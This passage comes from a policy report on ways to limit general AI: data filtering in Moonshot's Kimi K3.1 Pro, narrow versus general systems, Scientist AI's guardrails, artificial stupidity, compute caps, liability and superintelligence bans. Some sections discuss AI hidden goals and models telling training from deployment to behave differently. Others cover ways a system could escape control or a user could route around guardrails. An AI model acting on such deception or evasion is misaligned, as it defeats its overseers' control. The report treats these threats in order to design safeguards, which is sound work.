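In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data before it released the weights. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

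Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code an attacker has chosen. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company's previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

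The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. The extra training raised the score by 57 points with the security material included and by 48 points without it. About five-sixths of the improvement thus came from other training, or from security material that the company missed.

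This is probably because hacking overlaps with skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. Finding a flaw takes much the same work whether a programmer wants to fix it or exploit it. A model that is good at understanding large programs, running tests and correcting its own mistakes will be fairly good at both. Knowledge of a particular pathogen is easier to separate because most of the model's other work does not depend on it.

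The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* may understate what filtering can do, though, because K3.1 Pro was built on the finished K3 and kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot might have achieved more by filtering from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but that would have meant retraining a model with nearly three trillion parameters.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid releasing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more limited goal than making the model harmless. The cuts did some good by that standard. DeepSeek's rival downloadable model scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test. K3.1 Pro would have scored clearly higher without the cuts, and it scored slightly lower with them. But a company that aims only to stay behind the leaders will release more dangerous models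 whenever the leaders advance.

Moonshot argues that downloadable models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old programs that people rarely check. The cuts probably made the model less useful for this too, because they made it worse at exploiting flaws. A hospital would lose some help with defence, and its attackers would be able to do modestly less. Whether the hospital is better off depends on whether it or its attackers would have made more use of the model.

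A developer can remove one capability from a general model fairly durably, and with little loss of other abilities, if that capability depends on specialised facts. If it depends on general skill, the developer can either reduce it only a little or reduce it further and lose part of the general skill too.

### How much narrow systems could deliver

The case for a stricter limit on breadth depends on how much people would lose. Aguirre thinks AI tools could provide "(almost) everything" that people want without AGI, and that "we may lose surprisingly little". He points out that some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or model scientific data, are already narrow. AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, a leading general model of 2023. He argues that improving nuclear physics does not require an artificial nuclear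 physicist, because there are already human ones who would welcome better tools.

Part of this claim is easier to defend than it sounds, because Aguirre's tools are not all narrow. They include general systems that only answer questions and general systems that are no better than people. He also describes designs in between. For example, a developer could spend half of a fixed computing budget on general training and half on making the model excellent at a few things, which would give it near-human general ability and superhuman skill in its own field. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* describes a somewhat similar model, which the company built by training a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, one of its general models, on protein data.

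In late 2026, protein research provided a direct comparison between general and specialised systems. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Asked for a small protein that would attach to a particular target, for example, one model proposed two ways in which the molecules might fit together, then wrote a program to explore suitable shapes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, and oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, give these results:

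| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that attach to a target, in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Proteins built around a required piece of structure, judged by computer | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein, judged by computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

In the laboratory test, 35 of 322 designs (11%) attached to their targets. Each of the five targets had at least one successful design, but 18 of the 35 were for a single target. The 19% for RFdiffusion, a program built for designing proteins, comes from its original publication, so the two rates were not measured in one controlled comparison. GPT-6.2 also scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the task in the second row, where only OpenAI's unreleased model scored higher than RFdiffusion.

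OpenAI's own method also used the specialised models. In the laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and helped choose which designs to make. The general models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does. A laboratory that could not use GPT-6 would still have AlphaFold and RFdiffusion, so these results suggest it would lose fairly little at present.

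But this may soon change. OpenAI did not build GPT-6 for biology, yet on some tasks its models already match or beat programs that specialists designed for them. They also accept instructions in ordinary language, so a biologist can describe the shape and position she wants without learning a new program. If general models keep improving at this rate, a limit that hinders protein researchers only a little in 2026 could hinder them a great deal a few years later.

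Mathematics is a harder case for Aguirre's claim. General-purpose models produced the Navier–Stokes proof and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A narrow mathematical system might have found the same results, but nobody has shown this. Mathematicians could have kept working with weaker tools, as Aguirre would recommend, and perhaps reached the answers years later.

Developers have plenty of data and a clear measure of success for protein structures, but they have neither for much ordinary work. Someone opening a café may need help with a lease, a tax form, a menu and a broken website in the same week. A general assistant is useful to her largely because she does not have to find a separate tool for each. Narrow tools could cover all four tasks if somebody connected them well, though Drexler noted that a large enough set might itself become general. But the café owner does not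 need AGI, because the general models already on sale can do most of this work. She would therefore lose much less from a limit on further generality than from a return to narrow systems.

A limit would therefore mainly put at risk the benefits that only more general systems could bring, such as treatments for diseases that human researchers have been unable to treat. Aguirre admits that these would take longer and calls the delay "a real cost". He adds that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still be able to enjoy what it brings. His claim leaves out the tens of millions of people who die each year, to whom Bostrom gives great weight. The two men's real disagreement is over whether narrow tools could save most of these people, and the protein results are too early to settle it.

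Narrow systems can also do great harm. Aguirre himself would put an expert virology system under stricter regulation even if it only answered questions. Limiting breadth makes it harder for a system to take over many kinds of work or to act independently in unfamiliar situations, but it does little to stop a person from misusing a system that is excellent at one dangerous thing.

### Simpler systems where mistakes are dangerous

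The best case for choosing a narrow system now comes from ordinary safety engineering. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems. Steel and concrete limit what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no physical limits of this kind, so designers keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, they tend to add another layer of software instead of reconsidering the design. Eventually nobody fully understands what the system should do or should never do. Dobbe calls this the "curse of flexibility" and considers large general models the most extreme example.

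Dobbe's argument applies even if general models make few mistakes, because he distinguishes reliability, which is how often a component works as intended, from safety, which depends on everything around it. A face-recognition system may work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. A weather forecast may be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots have live measurements and training for sudden changes. Engineers therefore have to start from a particular use, work out what could go wrong there, and derive the requirements for each part. They cannot do this for a model meant for every use. Dobbe concludes that for many safety-critical uses, simpler models that engineers can analyse would make more sense.

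An insulin pump is safer when it can do only a few things. Engineers can list the readings it may receive and the doses it may give, then check that no reading leads to a dangerous dose. Putting a general model in the pump would make that check practically impossible. Patients lose nothing with the narrow system, because they don't need a pump that knows about poetry or tax law.

Dobbe's advice is harder to follow when engineers cannot list the dangerous situations beforehand. A program that detects only tumours may miss a collapsed lung in the same scan, and a self-driving car trained only on ordinary traffic may respond badly to a flood. Breadth can prevent some accidents, even though it makes a system harder to analyse. Dobbe's weather forecast example shows that a safe system can include a part that is sometimes wrong, which suggests a compromise. A hospital could let a general model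 suggest a diagnosis and a dose, as long as a doctor makes the decision and a simple program blocks any dose above the safe maximum.

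## Limiting what a system does on its own

A hospital can let a general model suggest a diagnosis but leave the decision to a doctor. This limits what the model does on its own without narrowing the range of problems it can work on. Some researchers want to apply the same rule to systems far more capable than today's, which could hold knowledge of every subject but would not be allowed to act on it.

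### Advice without action

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for limiting what a system does on its own in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute wanted to design an AGI whose goals would be safe for humanity. Karnofsky thought that launching one would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, even if a hundred leading experts had checked the design. He preferred what he called "tool AI".

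Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. He said that a tool and an agent both begin by working out which action would score highest, but the tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. Practically all software could run this way, so he expected that an AGI could too, and he saw no reason for such a program to trick its users.

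Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that showing someone a plan is harder than it sounds. A program cannot examine every plan for a complicated goal, so it has to use shortcuts, which partly determine the plan it finds. The user often cannot check the result. If the program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. The program also needs a standard for choosing what to tell the user. If the standard is the accuracy of the user's beliefs, telling a sick user that he is sure to die could score well, because he might give up treatment and die. If the standard is the user's satisfaction with the outcome, a false statement might score better than a true one.

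Yudkowsky accepted that a system of this kind might be the best option, but he argued that making it safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe. That seems right for plans that people cannot check, but less so for ones they can, such as a driving route.

He also disputed that software normally waits for approval, since computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without it. A system administrator who commented under Karnofsky's essay described letting a program act on its answer to a question, with as little human input as possible, once it answers that question reliably.

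### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, generalizes from this habit in a two-part argument. The first part is that agents are more useful, because people want a task done more than they want instructions for doing it. Having a person approve every step also slows the work down. If human checks take up half the time a trading firm needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of its decisions. More generally, if the checks take a share *h* of the total time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/*h*.

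Human checks can also lose most of their value. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the computers but still added a good deal by choosing among the suggested moves. From about 2007, however, they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

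By the same arithmetic, the pressure to remove people is weak when their decisions take up little of the total time. If a clinical trial takes three years and a committee needs a week to approve the plan, abolishing the committee would save less than 1% of the time. It should therefore be easier to keep people in charge of medical research than of share trading.

Branwen also argues that a system learns and computes better when it chooses its own actions. A program can learn faster if it picks which examples to study, which experiment to run next, or how long to work on a hard question. In a trial of several treatments, for instance, assigning more patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate can give much more precise results than dividing the patients equally. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can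 always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

The proof compares the performance of agents and tools, not their safety. An agent that answers as well as a tool can still do damage that the tool could not. Branwen also defines action broadly, including even a network's attention, which only determines how much each part of the input matters. A program can focus on one part of a protein without being able to send an email. Developers will want systems that choose how to compute and what to study, but they do not have to let those systems spend money or run commands.

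### The design of Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal for broad knowledge without independent action is *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues. They say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances", which are the means to act. Aguirre's autonomy combines the last two. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI that would have intelligence but no goals and almost no means to act.

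The system has two main components. The world model generates theories that could explain a set of observations. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it fits the observations and how short it is. As in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, each extra bit halves the starting weight. The inference machine answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Nobody could list all the theories, so a neural network learns to approximate the average. It keeps no memory of earlier questions.

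The training data also differ from a language model's. A model that learns to continue human writing may learn to imitate the writers, including their wish to persuade people or to stay alive. Scientist AI would record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth, and treat whether he was right as a separate question. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextualisation. In its example, the internet fills up with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would tend to repeat them, but Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who make them.

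### A farmer's question

Suppose a farmer has lost half a crop and asks whether spraying fungicide would restore next year's harvest. The world model finds two equally simple theories, a fungus and a drought. The leaves have spots, which are three times as likely with a fungus as with a drought, so the fungus gets a weight of 75% and the drought 25%. These figures and those below are invented.

| Theory | Weight | Harvest recovers with spraying | Harvest recovers without it |
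|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 75% | 80% | 10% |
| Drought | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Weighted average | | 65% | 12.5% |

The system returns 0.65 and stops. A program that used only the more likely theory would have returned 0.80, which is overconfident. The farmer can then ask about not spraying, get 0.125, and decide whether the difference is worth the cost.

An agent told to save the harvest would make a plan and carry it out. It might order the fungicide, book a contractor, check photographs of the leaves, and spray again if the spots returned. Any restriction that prevented this, such as a spending limit, would be an obstacle to its goal. Scientist AI has no such goal, but it leaves more to the farmer. If he does not ask whether the spray will kill his neighbour's bees, he will not find out from an answer of 0.65.

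A separate check, called a guardrail, is meant to catch serious harms of this sort. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, for example, someone asks whether a procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system calculates a probability of 55%. Before releasing this number, it estimates how likely harm would be if it released the number and if it gave no answer. If releasing the number would raise the risk too much, as it would with a 30% chance of harm, the user sees only "noprediction".

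The same check could screen an ordinary agent's actions before it takes them. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible reading, and would block the action if that chance was above a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could get around it. A guardrail for a very general agent would therefore have to be very general too.

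### Narrow systems from generated data

Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI to train narrow systems. They compare this to Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well is extremely difficult. A program can use the rules to generate any number of games and learn from them, which is how AlphaGo became better than any human. A world model could similarly generate hypothetical cases in one field, such as the effects of many possible compounds on a disease. A smaller network trained on those cases would learn little outside that field.

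This method could help most in fields where real data are scarce. The small system might also inherit some of the large one's ability to handle unfamiliar cases, which narrow systems often lack. But errors in the world model would pass into the generated cases, and generating more cases would not correct them. Like pruning, the method needs a general system to start from.

The same paper proposes an answer to Branwen's point about learning. A program would suggest the experiments most likely to reduce uncertainty between competing theories, and people would decide which to carry out. This would keep much of the advantage of letting a program choose its own data, but experiments would have to wait for human approval.

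### What LawZero has published

Bengio set up a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the design. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he wanted to put safety ahead of commercial aims. Its white paper of March 2026, by Fornasiere and colleagues, divides the system into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which estimates how probable they are. The generator does not have to be neutral, because it can do little without the estimator's approval. The white paper describes the work as under way and lists as unsolved the problem of how to get accurate answers about what would happen if the estimator gave a different answer.

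In July, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published a mathematical safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The paper specifies what contextualisation has to achieve but does not supply a finished method for it, and sorting the world's text into facts and claims is a large part of that work. Later that month, LawZero announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

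LawZero's *Research* also describes experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model that can detect such interference might be able to tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each.

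These publications describe a design for Scientist AI and some of the research behind it, not a finished system. It is uncertain whether a finished system would be competitive. LawZero rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, and reinforcement learning has done much to improve the reasoning of today's leading models. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the methods for generating theories had been tried only in particular fields and on short theories, and had not yet been shown to work on a larger scale.

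### Whether a predictor can acquire goals

A system trained only to predict might still learn to influence what it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who can make his forecast of a World Cup match correct by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. LawZero's remedy, "consequence invariance", requires that nothing in the training depend on what happens after people see an answer. The training compares the predictor's probabilities with a fixed dataset, so it never rewards the predictor for changing the world.

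This leaves open which answer to give when several would be correct. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the forecast is 5%, because its customers stay calm, but a 95% chance if the forecast is 95%, because they rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues propose that an ordinary program outside the predictor choose between them, using a written rule that people can inspect. The system could also estimate what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but that is less useful to someone deciding whether to publish it. Either way, a published forecast still influences what happens, and the designers who write the rule are responsible for that influence.

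A harder problem is that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals by chance. The July paper gives an upper limit on the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The paper groups possible predictors by how closely they match the ideal probabilities. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly chosen networks. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

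The argument for a small *R* is that a disaster would require many coordinated errors. If a harmful scheme needed the guardrail to miss the danger in 20 separate questions, and it missed each with an independent probability of one in ten, all 20 errors would occur together once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. But a hidden goal could cause all the errors, so they would be far from independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that networks with such a goal are extremely rare and that nothing in training favors them.

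Rarity alone proves little, because networks that can do arithmetic are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training still produces them. The argument therefore depends on *C*. Training rewards arithmetic because it improves predictions, whereas a goal of gaining power would have to become more common by accident. That is a sensible reason to expect *C* to be small, but nobody has measured *C* for a capable model. A network that predicts people well must also represent how people pursue goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on an online forum, predicts that the design will have the same kind of alignment failures as agents.

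Bengio and colleagues point to another safeguard, which is to make the system state the hypotheses behind an answer. A hidden aim should then either appear in its explanations or make its predictions worse. They concede that some of what a network represents may be impossible to put into words. The safeguard makes hidden goals harder to maintain but does not rule them out. This argument is considerably better than simply asserting that tools have no desires, but it does not cover an honest predictor that gives a dangerous answer because its data were poor.

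### Turning answers into actions

A user can supply the goal that the predictor lacks. A short program could list a thousand possible next steps, query the predictor for how likely each is to lead to the user's goal, carry out the best one, and include the result in the next round of queries. A 50-step job would take 50,000 queries, which is a lot for a person but not for a computer. The program would store the information from earlier queries, since the predictor would still retain nothing between them.

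Bengio and colleagues say that this would turn their system into an agent. They would use a second copy of Scientist AI to screen the questions and answers for harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop the public from asking what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a certain drug. This rule might be difficult to apply. A patient user could reconstruct the chemist's method by asking many questions that involve no agent, such as whether heating a mixture to a given temperature will produce a given compound. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop a doctor from asking whether patients are likely to take their pills.

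The screening is more promising because it looks at consequences instead of wording. However, each step of a harmful plan may seem harmless alone, so the system would have to examine a user's questions together, although the predictor itself keeps no memory. Anyone who obtained the weights could also run the predictor without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for security, laws and international treaties. Their design could reduce the danger of a system that acts on its own hidden goals, but it gives much less protection against a person who wants an agent and can build one.

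### The spread of personal agents

Companies already offer agents to the public. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser for tasks like filling in forms and ordering groceries, and in July it added an agent to ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues wrote that year that the leading companies were concentrating on agents able to plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. They thought competition between companies and between countries favoured more autonomous systems.

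This supports the first part of Branwen's argument. Someone who wants a flight booked has little use for the probability that a certain airline will be on time. Companies' product choices do not show how much independence customers will allow an agent, but a company that sold only advice would probably lose customers.

Supporters of non-agentic AI have a partial answer, since a guardrail could be sold to the companies that make agents. A one-second check on a purchase would hardly bother a customer, but the same delay could ruin a high-speed trading firm. Bengio and colleagues also hope that a safe way to get many of AI's benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on rules for the rest. The market alone will not produce these limits, because the buyer of an agent gets the convenience while other people bear part of the risk.

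Developers can also limit an agent's independence without removing it entirely. An agent could be allowed to draft emails but not send them, spend up to $50 without asking, or plan only a few steps ahead. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre asks for stronger assurance. He says the makers of a system that acts independently should state the probability that it will exceed its permitted limits and justify that figure, as engineers do for other dangerous machinery. He hopes that mathematical proofs about software could eventually provide some of these guarantees. That standard is demanding for an assistant that reads whatever arrives in its user's inbox, but it would be reasonable for a system that controls a power station.

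### Whether this limits general intelligence

Scientist AI would limit what general intelligence is used for and what it can do without people, but it would not limit general intelligence itself in the sense of this report. A system that could estimate the answer to any question, including questions in fields that were new to it, would have a great deal of general intelligence. Bengio and colleagues write that their AI is non-agentic "not because it lacks general intelligence".

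This may be the better kind of limit for someone who mainly fears that machines will escape human control, since it could preserve most of the scientific benefits. It does much less to reduce the other dangers. A government with the only first-rate forecaster would have a large advantage over its rivals and its own citizens, even if the forecaster had few or no goals of its own. Companies could also replace many analysts with it. Drexler's collection of services has a similar weakness, because it too offers general ability without a single agent in charge.

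LawZero's design may even lead to more general intelligence. Bengio and colleagues propose, among other uses, that it help researchers find out whether a superintelligent agent can be safe and, if so, how to build one. They think humanity might need such an agent to defend itself against a hostile system. Anyone who wants to limit general intelligence itself would have to restrict a successful Scientist AI too.

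## Limiting computing power

Every AI system needs computing power to learn and to run. Limiting it would therefore restrict both agents and predictors like Scientist AI. People could agree on such a limit without agreeing on what intelligence is. Some proposals apply to a single machine and others to a whole industry.

### A deliberately stupid machine

Programmers sometimes make software worse on purpose. A computer opponent in a shooting game could hit the player every time, so designers make it miss its first shot. Google's telephone assistant Duplex said "uh" while booking an appointment in a 2018 demonstration, though the task did not require it. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose the same approach as a safety measure. They would keep an AGI at or below the level of an average person to prevent it from getting far enough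 ahead of people to escape their control.

They base the hardware limits on estimates of the human brain, which performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so the machine's short-term memory would have room for just two or three references to items in its long-term memory. It would pause before interpreting a complicated picture and take longer over decisions with more possible outcomes. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of long-term storage unsafe because the machine could then hold a nearly full copy of Wikipedia.

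They admit that counting operations is not enough, because evolution did not design the brain to compute efficiently. A better-designed machine might do far more with the same number of operations, so they also want its structure to resemble the brain's. Since a machine with little memory could rent more online, they would forbid it to improve itself, either by building in a rule against rewriting its own code or by encrypting that code. They do not expect the machine to talk anyone into lifting these limits, because it would lack superhuman powers of persuasion. But human-level persuasion might be enough, since fraudsters regularly talk people into revealing their passwords.

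The last part of the design is a list of human biases to build in. The planning fallacy, which makes people underestimate how long things will take, would spoil any plan for a takeover. Status quo bias would favour inaction. The spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how closely others watch them, would make the machine behave just as well without supervision. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that such biases can also produce irrational behaviour and need careful handling. A machine that could not plan a takeover would probably also be bad at planning a hospital's shifts. The biases might not prevent a takeover either, since people have all of them and some people have still overthrown governments.

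The paper lists other weaknesses in its design. The design assumes that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks. Stopping a machine from improving itself may be very difficult, and may conflict with letting people correct it. The design would not scale up to a safe superintelligence. Such heavy constraints may also make general intelligence impossible.

Later models partly settle that last doubt. A language model with seven billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up seven gigabytes and can converse on a very wide range of subjects. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with nearly three trillion weights, would need about 300 times the permitted storage. Ten gigabytes therefore seems to leave room for a general but rather weak system. The paper also mentions Turing's suggestion that 10<sup>7</sup> bits might be enough, which would hold only about a million such weights. Nobody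 has built a general model that small, so a limit that strict would probably prevent general intelligence instead of making it safe.

Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, compare artificial stupidity with a rival approach that would enhance AI systems instead of restricting them. The rival approach focuses less on a system's intelligence than on whether it can consciously create and understand explanations. Whether a system understands may be the deeper question, but inspectors have no agreed test for it, whereas they can measure a machine's memory.

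Limiting the power of each machine also does not limit how many machines someone runs. Ten thousand mediocre systems working together might achieve much more than one. Because companies compete, the limit would need to apply to everyone.

### Caps for everyone

Aguirre would cap the total computation used to produce any AI system's output at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and the speed of any system at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. Developers would have to report their figures once a model passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second.

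Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. Together they perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and would reach the ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 290 days. A million chips would take 29 days. The ceiling would not affect a university or an ordinary business, but the largest AI companies could soon reach it. The speed limit is equivalent to 100,000 of these chips running at full capacity. If a company used 10,000 agents at once, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem, each agent could have ten chips.

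Besides the final training run, Aguirre would count every other computation that could have changed the result, including data preparation and the training of any other model that supplied data. If a company spent 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on a large model and then distilled it into a small one, the small model's total would include nearly all of that computation. Without this rule, a developer could split the work among several models and keep each one under the ceiling.

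His rules do not count trial models that people train and then discard, so a company could train twenty models, keep the best and declare only that one. This might matter a good deal if chance often determines which training runs acquire an ability, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with small networks.

Enforcement would rely on the chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced ones, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips used for AI. Each chip can hold a secret key for signing messages, which makes several kinds of control possible:

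- A regulator can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away.
- A chip can refuse to connect to any chip that is not on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- A licence can cover a fixed number of operations. When they run out, the chip stops until the regulator renews the licence.

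Aguirre says that existing AI chips already have the hardware needed for a first version. He proposes that the United States first ask companies to halt any training run likely to exceed the ceiling, then introduce registration and rules for chip makers within about a year. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, with power to lower or raise the ceiling.

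### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

As algorithms improve, any fixed ceiling on computing power allows more capable systems each year. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. The table shows how far a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have to fall to keep blocking the same systems, at that rate and at a slightly faster one.

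| Years after the cap begins | If needs fall 2.5-fold a year | If needs fall threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

At the faster rate, a ceiling left unchanged for three years will allow systems that would once have needed 27 times as much computing power. Lowering the ceiling to compensate would require the regulator to watch many more organisations. After a little over four years, the equivalent ceiling would be 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which 1,000 of the chips in the example can reach in 290 days, and far more organisations own 1,000 chips than own 100,000. Cheaper and faster chips would add to the difficulty.

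A cap might also slow improvements in algorithms, since researchers need computing power to test ideas. But Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and may have to be replaced by rules about risk or capability, so caps would mainly delay general intelligence.

### Making developers pay

For AGI short of superintelligence, Aguirre relies more on liability. In American law, someone harmed by a product often has to show that the maker was at fault, which is difficult when nobody can explain why a model did what it did. He would make developers strictly liable for systems that are highly autonomous, general and competent, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Liability would also be "joint and several". If an agent built by one company on another company's model wiped a clinic's records, the clinic could claim the full amount from either company, and the two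 would settle the shares between themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, that it had used less than a tenth of the computing power allowed by the caps, or that it was reliably controllable. Safety rules would also depend on whether a system was highly capable, general and autonomous. A system with only one of these three properties could be trained without any formalities. A system with two would need registration, an independent audit and an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low. A system with all three would need approval before training began, and its developer would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm before release.

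By these definitions, the best models on sale in December 2026 may already be in the top category. They carry out long tasks unsupervised, work in many fields and match experts in some, though Epoch AI's test suggests they do not yet match experts broadly. Given what happened in AISI's cybersecurity test, it is hard to see how any company could offer the guarantee. Applying the rules now might therefore take existing products off the market.

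Liability also works poorly against the largest dangers, because a bankrupt company cannot pay damages and nobody can sue after human extinction. Aguirre recognizes this and wants courts to be able to order dangerous work to stop. He also wants regulation to take over eventually.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, also favours product liability for AI companies, but he wants it instead of regulation through official approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The article also reports that the European Union's strict liability rules begin on 9 December 2026. Liability could work well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it relies on the harm being small enough for the company to pay for afterwards.

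### Bans on superintelligence

It is too late to prevent general intelligence altogether, but some proposals would prevent a much higher level of it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Signatories ranged from Yoshua Bengio to the businessman Richard Branson. The short statement could attract such a varied group partly because it leaves out how to define superintelligence and who would enforce the ban.

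The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, supplied much of this detail in a draft international agreement a month later. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, monitor training above 10<sup>22</sup>, and restrict research that makes AI more powerful or efficient. Its ceiling is a thousandth of Aguirre's, and the 100,000 chips in the example would reach it in about seven hours. The leading models of early 2025 were trained with more computation than this. The draft would thus prevent superintelligence by stopping the growth of general intelligence well below it. The limits on research address the weakness of fixed caps, but they would require policing what scientists study, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

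In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. The same month, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on it, along with a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

The American definition of superintelligence is surprisingly broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale qualify. Because the penalties run up to 20 years in prison, companies would need to know exactly which systems the ban covers. A second criterion covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is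 closer to what people fear, but nobody could safely test a system for that ability by letting it try.

In March, Sanders had also introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws on the dangers of AI. This would hold back computing power of every kind. Existing data centres could still train larger models with better algorithms, while a hospital that wanted more capacity for a program that reads scans would have to wait.

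### Slowing down without stopping

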